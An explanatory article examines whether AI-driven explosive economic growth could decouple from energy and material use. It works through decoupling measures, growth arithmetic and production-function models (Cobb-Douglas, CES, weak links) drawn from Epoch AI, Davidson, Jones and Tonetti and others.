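# Can AI-driven explosive growth decouple from energy and material use?

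## What would it mean for explosive growth to decouple from energy and materials?

Decoupling means economic growth without matching growth in natural resource use or environmental harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, made it a policy goal in 2001 and defined it as breaking the link between "environmental bads" and "economic goods". Business groups had already promoted much the same idea in the early 1990s under the name "eco-efficiency", according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Decoupling natural resource use and environmental impacts from economic growth* (2011). The debate has mostly been about whether economies growing by 2 or 3% a year can keep doing so without running down resources or heating the climate.

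Some economists and AI researchers argue that once machines can do nearly all human work, an economy could expand its workforce as fast as it could build machines, and world output might then grow by 30% a year or more. Output today depends on fuel, ore, sand, timber and crops. For output to grow by 30% a year, either the supply of these would have to grow at a similar rate, or the economy would have to need hardly any more of them each year.

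### Output and explosive growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. To avoid counting steel once at the mill and again inside a car, statisticians add up value added, which is the value of each producer's output minus what the producer paid others for inputs. Real GDP removes inflation, so it rises only when people produce more or better things. Because GDP measures market value rather than mass or energy, a haircut and a bag of cement that sell for the same price add the same amount to it. Output could therefore conceivably grow while energy and material use stayed flat.

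In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, say explosive growth occurs when inflation-adjusted world output in some year exceeds 130% of its maximum over all previous years. Comparing output with its earlier maximum excludes a world that is only recovering from a catastrophe. They also require that statistical agencies measure output at least as well as agencies in today's richest economies do, which includes counting new kinds of product. This requirement matters because if half of what people buy did not exist two years earlier, the growth rate depends heavily on how statisticians value the new things.

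The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so 30% is roughly ten times that rate. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3.1% growth and in a little over two and a half years at 30%. After ten years, it is 36% larger at the lower rate and nearly fourteen times as large at the higher one.

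### Measuring what the economy takes in

Throughput is the physical flow of energy and materials that an economy takes in, uses and discards. Statisticians sort the materials into biomass, fossil fuels, metal ores and non-metallic minerals such as sand and gravel. *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, a page by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts the world total at more than 100 billion tonnes a year. Such totals usually leave out the soil and waste rock that miners move to reach the ore. Including them would roughly double the figure, according to a rule of thumb UNEP gave in 2011.

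A country's measured material use can vary widely depending on what is counted. Domestic material consumption covers the material that an economy uses directly, and UNEP's *SDG Indicator 12.2.2* tracks it for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The material footprint covers all the raw material extracted worldwide to supply what the country finally buys. If a country closes its steelworks and imports cars, its domestic consumption includes the weight of the cars. The ore and coking coal used to make them count towards the steelmaking country's domestic consumption, but towards the importing country's footprint. UNEP's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) notes the opposite case, in which a country with large mines has high domestic consumption only because it mines for export.

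Globally, territorial and footprint measures of energy and material use should agree, since every import is another country's export. Explosive growth refers to world output, so moving heavy industry abroad cannot help decouple it from energy and material use. Decoupling in one country is therefore weak evidence unless it also appears in that country's footprint, which includes the energy and materials used to make its imports.

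Energy needs a similar distinction, between primary energy and useful exergy. Primary energy is the energy in coal, crude oil, gas and other sources as they are found in nature. Much of it is lost before it does anything useful. A petrol engine, for example, turns perhaps a quarter of the energy in its fuel into motion and loses the rest as heat. Exergy is the part of energy that could in principle do work, which is nearly all of it for electricity and very little for a tank of lukewarm water. Useful exergy is what remains after conversion losses, as motion, high-temperature heat or light. Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr, whom UNEP's 2011 report cites, are among the researchers who regard exergy as an indispensable driver of growth.

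The choice of energy measure affects how much decoupling appears. Statisticians generally count all the fuel that goes into a coal plant, although more than half of its energy escapes as waste heat. For a solar farm, they count only the electricity that comes out. When a grid swaps coal for solar, primary energy per unit of GDP therefore falls even though customers receive the same electricity. The fuel savings are real, but they have a limit. If an economy turns a quarter of its primary energy into useful exergy and needs a fixed amount of useful exergy per unit of output, perfect conversion would let output quadruple on the same primary energy, though physics does not allow this in practice. At 30% annual growth, output would quadruple in a little over five years, and further growth would need more energy.

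### Degrees and kinds of decoupling

Relative decoupling means that resource use grows, but more slowly than output. Absolute decoupling means that resource use stays flat or falls while output grows. UNEP expresses relative decoupling as an elasticity between 0 and 1. The energy-output elasticity is the percentage change in energy use that goes with a 1% change in output. At an elasticity of 1, energy use grows at the same rate as output, and at 0 it stays flat. In 2011, UNEP considered relative decoupling fairly common and absolute reductions in resource use rare.

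Decoupling can also refer to either resource use or environmental impact. Resource decoupling means using less energy, ore, water or land per unit of output. Impact decoupling means doing less environmental damage per unit of output, for instance by emitting less carbon dioxide (CO2) for each unit of energy. One can improve while the other worsens. UNEP's example is carbon capture, in which a power station traps its CO2 and stores it underground. The capture equipment uses energy, so the plant burns more fuel to supply the same electricity but emits far less CO2.

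In 2025, world GDP grew by 3.1%, energy demand by 1.3% and energy-related CO2 emissions by about 0.4%, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Energy per unit of GDP therefore fell by a little under 2%, and CO2 per unit of energy by a little under 1%. This was relative decoupling, since energy use and emissions still rose.

Much of the literature on decoupling is about emissions, which *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Wiedenhofer, Virág and colleagues, 2020) treats as a separate research stream from energy and materials. Decoupling explosive growth from emissions would answer only part of the question. An economy that ran entirely on sunlight could use fourteen times today's energy and emit almost no CO2 in operation, but it would still need to find land and copper for the panels and install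 them in time.

### The growth identity

Energy intensity is energy used per unit of output. Write E for energy use, Y for real output and I for intensity, and by definition

E = I × Y

Energy use is output times energy intensity, so for small changes its growth rate is roughly output growth minus the rate at which intensity falls. In 2025, output grew 3.1% and intensity fell about 1.8%, which fits the 1.3% growth in energy use.

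At 30% the shortcut is too crude, because the two changes compound. If output grows by a fraction y in a year and intensity falls by a fraction d, energy use is multiplied by (1 + y)(1 − d). It stays flat when

d = y / (1 + y)

If output grows by 30% a year (y = 0.30), energy intensity must fall by 0.30/1.30, or about 23%, every year to keep energy use constant. At 3.1% growth, it must fall by only 3.0% a year.

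One year of this might be manageable, since a 23% fall in energy use per unit of output could come partly from shifting energy from low-value to high-value uses. A single year above the 130% line would meet Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. But if this continued for ten years, a unit of output would have to use about 7% of the energy it uses now. At the recent rate of decline, close to 2% a year, that would take about 130 years.

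At the COP28 climate conference in Dubai in 2023, nearly 200 governments agreed to double the rate of energy efficiency improvement to 4% a year by 2030. The world is well short of that goal, according to the IEA's *Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025*. Meeting it would cut world energy use by about 1% a year if GDP grew at 3.1%, but energy use would still rise by 25% a year if GDP grew at 30%.

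These calculations assume that intensity falls at a fixed annual rate, however fast output grows. It may instead fall faster when the economy grows faster, because old equipment is replaced sooner and AI that speeds up research might also speed up research on efficiency. This can be modelled as a constant elasticity of energy use with respect to output, which the 2025 figures put at 1.3 divided by 3.1, or about 0.42. If that ratio held at 30% growth, intensity would fall by about 14% a year and energy use would rise by about 12%. One year is a poor basis for estimating an elasticity, and 2025 was unusual, with less demand for cooling than in 2024. Still, the result depends heavily on which assumption is used.

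| If output grows 30% a year and energy intensity… | Annual fall in intensity | Annual growth in energy use | Energy use after ten years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps falling at about its 2025 rate | 2% | 27% | 11 |
| falls at the rate governments set as a goal at COP28 | 4% | 25% | 9 |
| follows a constant elasticity of 0.42 | 14% | 12% | 3 |
| falls at the break-even rate | 23% | 0% | 1 |

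The same arithmetic applies to materials, measured in tonnes instead of joules. It applies separately to each essential input, so a rapid fall in energy use per unit of output would not make up for a shortage of copper.

An identity holds by definition, so it does not show what causes what. If Ayres and Warr are right that useful exergy drives growth, better engineering could not lower intensity to meet the break-even figure while growth continued at 30%. An economy that held its energy supply flat would no longer grow at that rate.

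### Two ways it could be physically possible

Explosive growth can be compatible with physical limits in two ways. The economy could decouple, producing about 30% more value each year from roughly the same joules and tonnes. Or energy and material use could also grow explosively, with mines, power plants and factories multiplying about as fast as GDP. In a mixed case where energy use per unit of output fell by 10% a year, energy use would still have to grow by 17% a year, doubling about every four and a half years.

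Growth detached from energy and materials requires people to want, and pay for, things that take little matter or energy to supply. Such things exist in principle. UNEP's 2011 report gives the example of a bird's song, which can inspire one composer and be just as good for the next. It is uncertain whether such goods could make up nearly all of a growing economy while food, housing and transport shrank to a vanishing share of it. Growth that uses more energy and materials doesn't face this demand problem, because an economy that expands by building power stations and machines uses them to build more. It is limited instead by construction time, the energy needed to make new equipment and, eventually, the size of the planet. If material use per unit of output did not fall, ten years of 30% annual growth would raise extraction from 100 billion tonnes a year to nearly 1.4 trillion.

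The next sections begin with growth models and what happens in them when energy is scarce. The long record of energy and material use, the tendency of efficiency gains to encourage more use, and the prospects for digital goods all bear on whether output could decouple. How fast an automated economy could build its own energy supply, and how large it could become on Earth, bear on whether energy and material use could explode.

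### Who disagrees

Growth theorists, who model output as the product of labour, capital and technology, tend to see explosive growth as a natural result of machines replacing workers. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They object that arguments from physical limits are seldom quantified, though they list land and energy among the inputs that might hold growth back. Green-growth economists argue that good policy can separate growth from environmental harm, and the foreword to UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) likewise calls decoupling "both possible and profitable". But these economists are considering ordinary growth rates, and even the improved path in the foreword cuts the growth of material use by only 30%.

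Ecological economists see the economy as a physical system inside a finite environment, and doubt that absolute decoupling can go far even at 3% growth. Wiedenhofer and colleagues, whose work is close to this tradition, examined 835 empirical studies and found that in the great majority, researchers treated decoupling as a statistical problem and barely considered the thermodynamics of energy and materials. Researchers who study automated industry accept that growth needs matter and energy, but they expect AI to supply both. Some call this process an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories.

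## How do growth models produce explosive growth, and what do they leave out?

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs. The best known is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour, and A is technology, meaning how much a given stock of machines and workers can produce. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.35, a common estimate, doubling the capital stock raises output by about 27%. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. They usually justify it by arguing that if an economy built a second copy of every factory and staffed it the same way, it should produce twice as much.

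People invest part of output in new capital, so capital can keep pace with output, but doubling output does not double the workforce. Each worker therefore has more machines to use, and each extra machine adds less output than the last, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines keeps rising. Growth from investment alone therefore fades, and lasting growth has to come from better technology or more workers.

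### Labour as something an economy can build

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that labour once grew with output too. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. The growth rate of the world economy took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. This feedback ended in the late nineteenth century, when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since about 1900, output per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly steady 2% a year.

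AI that could do nearly all human work would restore the loop, with AI systems in the place of extra people. Spending on chips would then add to the workforce just as spending on machines adds to capital. Economists can lump the two together into a single stock, K, and write output as simply proportional to it:

Y = a × K

If each dollar of capital yields a dollars of output a year, people save a share s of output, and a share d of capital wears out each year, the economy grows at a rate of s × a − d. Growth does not fade because capital has no diminishing returns.

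The speed of growth depends on how much output each dollar of capital produces. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a world capital stock of about $450 trillion and output of about $110 trillion a year, or 24 cents of output per dollar of capital. At that ratio, an economy that reinvested all its output would grow by at most 24% a year, and by less after replacing worn-out capital. Explosive growth therefore requires AI to raise output per dollar of capital, which it could do by cheaply supplying the labour that is now scarce.

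Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap that labour would have to be. In their model, investors put money into either ordinary capital or AI workers, and technology stays the same. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI that can replace one average worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output saved. They assume the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, and estimate that this much computing costs about $15,000. At that price, 30% growth would require an economy to save about 20% of its output, a rate Western countries have reached in the past. Each dollar of machines and AI workers would then yield about $1.50 of output a year, six times as much as now.

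In this model, a tenfold rise in the cost of an AI worker divides the growth rate by five. If matching the brain took 10¹⁶ operations a second, a figure at the high end of the estimates Erdil and Besiroglu cite, growth would be about 6% rather than 30%. They agree that explosive growth would then look unlikely at current prices, but they expect computing to keep getting cheaper. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial welding robot costs around $100,000, and adding one to every AI worker would cut growth to about 7%, unless mass production made robots much cheaper.

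Energy appears in this calculation only as a cost. A $30,000 energy bill makes up about half of the assumed cost of running a chip for three years, and the calculation holds that bill constant while the number of AI workers multiplies. The paper acknowledges that its estimate ignores the effect of rising demand on the price of computation.

### How research makes growth accelerate

Constant returns give growth that is fast but steady. Acceleration comes from research. An idea, unlike a machine, does not wear out or run short when more people use it, so a larger economy can spend more on research and apply the results everywhere at once. Erdil and Besiroglu write the growth rate of technology as proportional to

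A^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is spending on research, λ measures how much extra spending speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder each improvement becomes as technology advances. In the long run, doubling research spending multiplies the level of technology by 2^(λ/φ). They take λ/φ to be about 0.32, an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and other economists who found in 2020 that new ideas were getting harder to find. Doubling research therefore raises technology by about 25%.

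If an economy doubles its capital, AI workers and research, constant returns double its output and better technology adds another 25%, for a total of 2.5 times. Output has grown by more than the inputs, so there is proportionally more to reinvest, and the next doubling comes sooner. Growth can accelerate even with diminishing returns to capital and AI workers. If doubling them raised output by only 60%, the 25% from research would bring the total to exactly double. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 comes from this case, since 2^0.68 is about 1.6. Growth accelerates as long as the returns to inputs that people can build are above that threshold.

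In a 2020 review of models of AI and growth, the economists Trammell and Korinek found outcomes ranging from a modest acceleration to infinite output in finite time, according to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary. Infinite output is a mathematical result that no physical economy could reach. Davidson, who adapts existing growth models, gives the example of a simple curve that fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE and goes to infinity by 2047. He lists this as one objection to such models. The curve must stop describing the economy before then, but nothing in the equations above would stop its rise.

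### Adding a natural resource

*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, does have a place for nature. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing, larger training runs let AI perform more of the economy's tasks, and the remaining computing runs "digital workers" who perform them. Output is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

where T is the combined work of people and digital workers, and F is a fixed stock of land or natural resources. The exponent μ sets how much nature matters. Users can choose any value from 0 to 0.3, but the default is 0, so nature has no effect on output unless a user switches it on.

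A simpler version shows what switching it on would do. Suppose that machines do all the work, that everything people can build forms one stock K, and that the economy also uses a resource R, such as a fixed annual supply of energy, with an exponent of 0.05:

Y = A × K^0.95 × R^0.05

In a competitive market, the exponent of 0.05 also means that the resource's owners receive 5% of the economy's income. If capital grows a thousandfold and R stays the same, output grows by a factor of 1,000^0.95, or about 708, so output per unit of capital falls by only about 29%.

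| Resource's share of income | Output after capital grows 1,000-fold | Fall in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 708 times | 29% |
| 10% | 501 times | 50% |
| 30% | 126 times | 87% |

If a fixed resource earned 5% of income, an economy that began growing at 30% a year and kept saving the same share of output would still be growing at about 20% when its capital had grown a thousandfold. If nothing wore out, that would take about 30 years, compared with 25 if the resource did not matter. Research would make the resource even less of an obstacle. Growth begins to accelerate when the returns to what people can build pass 0.68, and here they would be 0.95. By this reasoning, a fixed input could take almost a third of income without preventing explosive growth.

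This is why someone who works with Cobb-Douglas functions may see physical limits as a minor drag on growth. But the function assumes that output can decouple from energy use. In the example, the economy produces 708 times as much from the same energy, even if nobody has invented anything. Keeping energy use flat at 30% annual growth requires energy use per unit of output to fall 23% a year, and in a Cobb-Douglas economy this happens simply because people build more machines.

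It happens because the function has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which means that when the price of the resource doubles relative to the price of capital, users halve the amount they use per unit of capital. The resource becomes 708 times as expensive, its users cut back by the same factor, and its share of spending stays at 5%. In practice, more capital can save some energy through insulation, heat recovery and better motors. However, no quantity of machines can melt a tonne of steel with 1/708 of the heat, so the economy would need to give up steel or nearly everything else that takes heat or motion to produce. If the elasticity is below 1, the resource's share of spending rises as it becomes scarce, so its small share today is a poor guide to how much it would limit growth.

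### How the forecasters treat physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu leave resources out of their equations and check separately whether they would limit growth. They compare the sunlight reaching the Earth with world energy use and conclude that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. Elsewhere in the same paper, they put human use at about 0.01% of that sunlight, which would leave room for ten-thousandfold growth. The second figure is closer, because the world uses about 20 trillion watts, half what their first estimate assumes. For land, they note that built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million habitable square kilometres, which leaves room for around 67-fold growth. They argue that the economy could grow explosively for a while even if resource use had to grow in proportion to output.

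That is a reasonable argument about how large an economy could become. At 30% a year, 67-fold growth takes 16 years, far longer than the single year that their definition requires. But the amount of sunlight doesn't show how fast people could build solar farms, or the mines and factories that supply them. Their evidence on speed is that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, and AI would only need to double that peak rate. They also find that delays between investing and having working equipment reduce growth only slightly, unless investment adjusts much more slowly than the rest of the economy grows. Neither point shows whether mines and power plants in particular could expand at 30% a year. China could also buy ore, fuel and machinery from a much larger world economy, which the world as a whole cannot do.

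They also make a rougher estimate from history. Growth has sped up about 30-fold since agriculture began, and one new bottleneck, slowing population growth, has appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again. They consider this too high, and judge it "unlikely" that land, energy or capital would prevent explosive growth and "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would. But they list as an open question whether they have overlooked other physical inputs, and they do not discuss metal ores. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their review, adds that people could use resources much more efficiently if doing so allowed much faster growth. The Cobb-Douglas example makes the same assumption.

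Another objection is that if statisticians do not count what AI systems consume, explosive growth has to come from people consuming more, and raising one person's consumption may be harder than adding more people. Erdil and Besiroglu reply, in part, that bringing everyone up to the living standards of the richest would multiply output many times over without new technology, provided that resource constraints are loose enough.

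Davidson gives natural resources little attention. When a reader asked whether AI could decouple growth from energy use, he replied that he had not looked into it in depth, but would expect large increases in both energy use and energy efficiency. He suggested that energy supply might grow through solar power across the world's deserts, and that efficiency might rise through AI doing people's work, faster technical progress and new products that need little energy, such as virtual realities. He therefore expected both some decoupling and rapid physical expansion, but did not estimate either.

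### The knife-edge objection

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects that the results of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu follow almost trivially from their assumptions about returns. If the returns to capital are even slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if they are slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Hammond thinks it makes such models useful as toys but not as forecasts. He does not accept that research solves this problem, because the 0.32 estimate comes from an economy where researchers are scarce. He expects it to fall towards zero as AI researchers become plentiful, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. He predicts a temporary and possibly dramatic increase in growth, but doubts that it would ever stay at 30%.

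The objection is right about the very long run but matters less over a few decades. In the Cobb-Douglas example without research, the returns to capital are 0.95, below the knife edge of 1, so growth fades. But it fades so slowly that it is still about 20% a year after capital has expanded a thousandfold. Whether returns are 0.95 or 1 matters much less than whether a scarce input can be replaced at all. Hammond's doubt about extrapolating from present conditions is harder to answer, and it applies equally to the elasticity of substitution.

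### Models with bottlenecks

Other economists think substitution is much harder, though the scarce input in their models is human labour. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic model, which the economist Matt Clancy explains in *The Great Inflection?*, his debate with Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose that inventing new technology involves many tasks, all of them necessary, and that each takes 1% more hours every year as ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, the people who used to do them can help with the rest, and the two effects cancel out. Growth stays at 2% a year despite continual automation, much as it did in the twentieth century. It becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or machines take over every task.

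Besiroglu replied that AI could take over many tasks at once, because the computing behind it grows much faster than any earlier kind of machine, and that investors would target the tasks holding up the rest. He put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, assuming AI that could do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Both estimates are for growth of at least ten times the past rate that lasts for a decade or more, a stricter test than a single year.

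Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. If machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities, and those tasks now account for a share x of the economy's costs, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity. Software is about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Automating the mental work that accounts for about a third of GDP would raise it by about 18%. Even if machines did 95% of tasks at no cost, output would be less than four times as large. The arithmetic would be the same if the scarce 5% were energy instead of labour, whereas the Cobb-Douglas function, with the same 5% share, allowed output to grow 708-fold and keep going.

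Most of this gap comes from the choice of elasticity. *GATE* sets the elasticity between tasks at about 0.6 by default, and at that value Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a hundredfold increase instead of a fourfold one. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Another difference is that Erdil and Besiroglu let workers displaced by machines move to the remaining tasks, which loosens a labour bottleneck considerably. With 10% of tasks left to people and an elasticity of 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold if those workers move, or tenfold if they stay out of work.

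Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, letting machines take over both production and research. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If AI continues that pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaved like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth would be nearly 10% by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites a version of their paper in which growth in the faster case reaches 13% by 2040, and forecasts at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

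These simulations are uncertain for two reasons. First, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. Second, the slow case is close to its own threshold for explosive growth, which it crosses if a measure of increasing returns, combining the effects of research, automation and reinvestment, exceeds 1. They estimate this measure at 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year. A value of 0.90 would imply 9%.

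Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only once the vast majority of the weak links are gone. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating the last task removes the last limit, and output then depends on capital alone. The model contains no fuel, metal or land, so nothing else can become the weak link after labour.

### Physical tasks and physical inputs

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds physical work to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which AI can do any task given enough computing power and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Bara splits tasks into mental and physical ones and assumes physical tasks need far more computing power, or an unlimited amount. This follows Moravec's paradox, the observation that moving and handling objects, which people find easy, takes machines far more computation than logic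 or mathematics.

People keep working at an essential physical task in two cases. In one, the supply of computing has an upper limit that is too low for machines to do all of the task. In the other, computing can grow forever, but no amount of it is enough for the task. If output is a Cobb-Douglas function of mental and physical work, and the physical part has an exponent of β, then

growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of computing + β × growth of physical labour's output

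In Bara's numerical example, β is 0.5 and computing grows by about 22% a year. If physical work did not improve at all, output would grow at roughly half that rate. Machines take over mental work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92.

The 80-year gap depends on debatable numbers. Bara assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹ operations, ten million times as many as an hour of mental work. The brain does both kinds of work, and the estimate of its speed that Erdil and Besiroglu rely on comes to about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, nearly 300 times fewer than Bara's figure for physical work. Faster growth in computing would also shorten the wait. If computing doubled every year, machines would take over physical work in about 27 years. Bara makes a good case that robots could arrive much later than office AI, which would delay an industrial explosion, but does not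 model what robots would need once they arrived. The model counts jobs such as laying bricks as physical tasks and leaves out the supply of bricks.

### What each model includes

The table lists what each model includes in its growth calculation. "Checked separately" means the researchers considered a constraint outside the equations that produce their main result.

| Model | Energy supply | Ores | Land | Construction time | Waste heat | Emissions |
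|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, research feedback | Checked separately | No | Checked separately | Checked separately | No | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, AI workers | Only as a fixed price | No | Checked separately | Checked separately | No | No |
| *GATE* | Only as a cap on computing | Optional, off by default | Optional, off by default | Extra cost for fast investment | From computing only | No |
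| Aghion, Jones and Jones | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Jones and Tonetti | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bara | No | No | No | No | No | No |

*GATE* is the most comprehensive model, but its constraints are loose. Its cap on computing assumes the best conventional chips that theory allows, running on 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. By Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the brain's computing power, that is enough for nearly two million digital workers for each human worker alive today. The model leaves out heat from factories, vehicles and other sources. It also adds a modest cost for building ordinary capital quickly. Expanding the world's capital by 30% in a year, while replacing what wears out, costs only about 18% more than building the same equipment slowly. This cost assumption comes from studies of investment in ordinary economies, where nobody has tried to build that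 fast.

Energy is hard to place in models like these because people can build power stations but not the sunlight, land and ore that the stations need. Erdil and Besiroglu list energy in one place with capital and computing as an input that investment can increase, and in another as an input that might hold growth back, and both are partly right. A model could include this by making the energy sector compete with AI for investment, with its own construction times and demand for materials. Researchers who study how industries supply one another have estimated how fast such an economy could grow, but none of the models in the table does this. If energy supply grew more slowly than capital, output would depend on how well capital could replace energy, and the Cobb-Douglas and weak-link formulas would then give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds.

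## How far can output grow if energy supply does not?

People spend only a small part of their income on energy. In the Cobb-Douglas example, output could grow 708-fold on a fixed energy supply, but only because energy's share of income stays at 5% however scarce energy becomes. If that share rises with scarcity, a fixed energy supply can stop explosive growth within a couple of decades or even a few years.

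### What a cost share measures

Economists who conclude that energy matters little because its cost share is small are relying on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, if one industry in an efficient economy becomes 1% more productive, total output rises by 1% multiplied by that industry's sales as a share of GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which an economy spends 20% of its GDP on a technology that becomes 10% less productive, and GDP eventually falls by about 2%.

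The theorem works because a firm buys energy until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs, so the price of energy reflects the value of that last unit. If energy accounts for 5% of all spending, losing 1% of the energy supply should reduce output by about 0.05%, and losing 10% by about 0.5%.

But this holds only for the last few units. A household that loses 1% of its electricity turns off a lamp, while one that loses 90% can't keep its food cold. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) compare the retailer Walmart with the electricity industry. Each has sales of about 4% of US GDP, so Hulten's theorem implies that equally large losses of either would do equal damage. They show that the theorem is only a first approximation, which becomes less accurate as the shock gets bigger. When an input is hard to replace, its share of spending rises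 as it becomes scarce, so each further loss does more damage than the one before.

A better approximation uses the average of the shares before and after the shock. Baqaee and Farhi apply this to the oil crises of the 1970s. Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, and they estimate that by 1980 oil production was 13% below its earlier trend. The estimated loss is 0.23% of world output using the 1972 share and 0.61% using the average share of 4.7%.

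If doubling all inputs doubles output, an economy that multiplies its machines and workers by ten without using more energy has the same energy per machine, and so the same output per machine, as the original economy would after losing 90% of its energy. Hulten's theorem is a poor guide to a change that large.

The same mechanism reduces the gains when one industry becomes much more productive. If other industries depend on inputs it cannot supply, its prices fall and its share of the economy shrinks. US productivity grew by about 68% between 1948 and 2014. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that it would have grown by about 87% if each industry had kept its 1948 share of the economy, but spending shifted towards industries where productivity grew slowly.

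### A production function in which energy can run short

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function lets the energy share change. Write X for everything people can build, including AI workers, and E for energy, and measure both, along with output Y, as multiples of their starting levels. If energy starts with a share θ of income, then

Y = [(1 − θ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + θ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

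Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between X and energy, a different quantity from the energy-output elasticity. At σ = 0, every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each input. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function.

Suppose θ is 5% and σ is 0.5. The exponents inside the brackets become −1, and the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05/E)

If X grows tenfold and E stays at 1, output is 1 / (0.095 + 0.05), or about 6.9 times its starting level. Energy's share of income is its part of that sum, 0.05 / 0.145, or about 34%. As X keeps growing, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays at 0.05, so output can approach 20 times its starting level but never exceed it. For any elasticity below 1, the ceiling is

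(1/θ)^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use the same expression for weak links, with human labour in place of energy. At σ = 0.2, output can reach at most 2.1 times its starting level.

The table's estimate of time assumes that output initially grows by 30% a year, people always reinvest the same share of it, nothing wears out, and technology does not improve.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after other inputs grow tenfold | Energy's share of income at that point | Ceiling on output | Years until growth falls to 3.1% |
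|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | nearly 100% | 2.1 times | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 34% | 20 times | 20 |
| 0.65 | 8.1 times | 15% | 260 times | 36 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.9 times | 5% | none | 550 |

The first tenfold expansion is much the same at 0.65 as at 1, and not very different at 0.5, so data from only the early years of a boom would make it hard to tell which case applied. At 0.5, though, growth falls back to today's rate after about 20 years, when output is 13 to 14 times its starting level and energy accounts for two-thirds of all income.

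Real machines wear out, which lowers the limit on output. Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, point out two limits to replacing energy with capital. First, any amount of output needs some minimum of energy, however many machines people use. Second, making and repairing machines takes energy, so a larger capital stock uses more of the energy it was meant to save.

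If energy earned a third of income, companies would have a very strong incentive to supply more of it. We assume fixed supply here to find out how much output growth depends on expanding it.

### How fast energy-saving technology would have to improve

Better technology can substitute for a larger energy supply. If each unit of energy becomes B times as productive, B × E replaces E in the formula, and the ceiling rises by a factor of B. When σ is 0.5, doubling energy productivity raises the ceiling from 20 to 40.

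Stern and Kander define this kind of progress broadly, to include making existing products with less energy and inventing new uses for energy, such as steam engines and computers. Unlike useful exergy, B is therefore not limited by the efficiency of engines and power stations. If it were, and perfect conversion could at most quadruple what an economy gets from its primary energy, output could reach at most 80 times its starting level. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 17 years.

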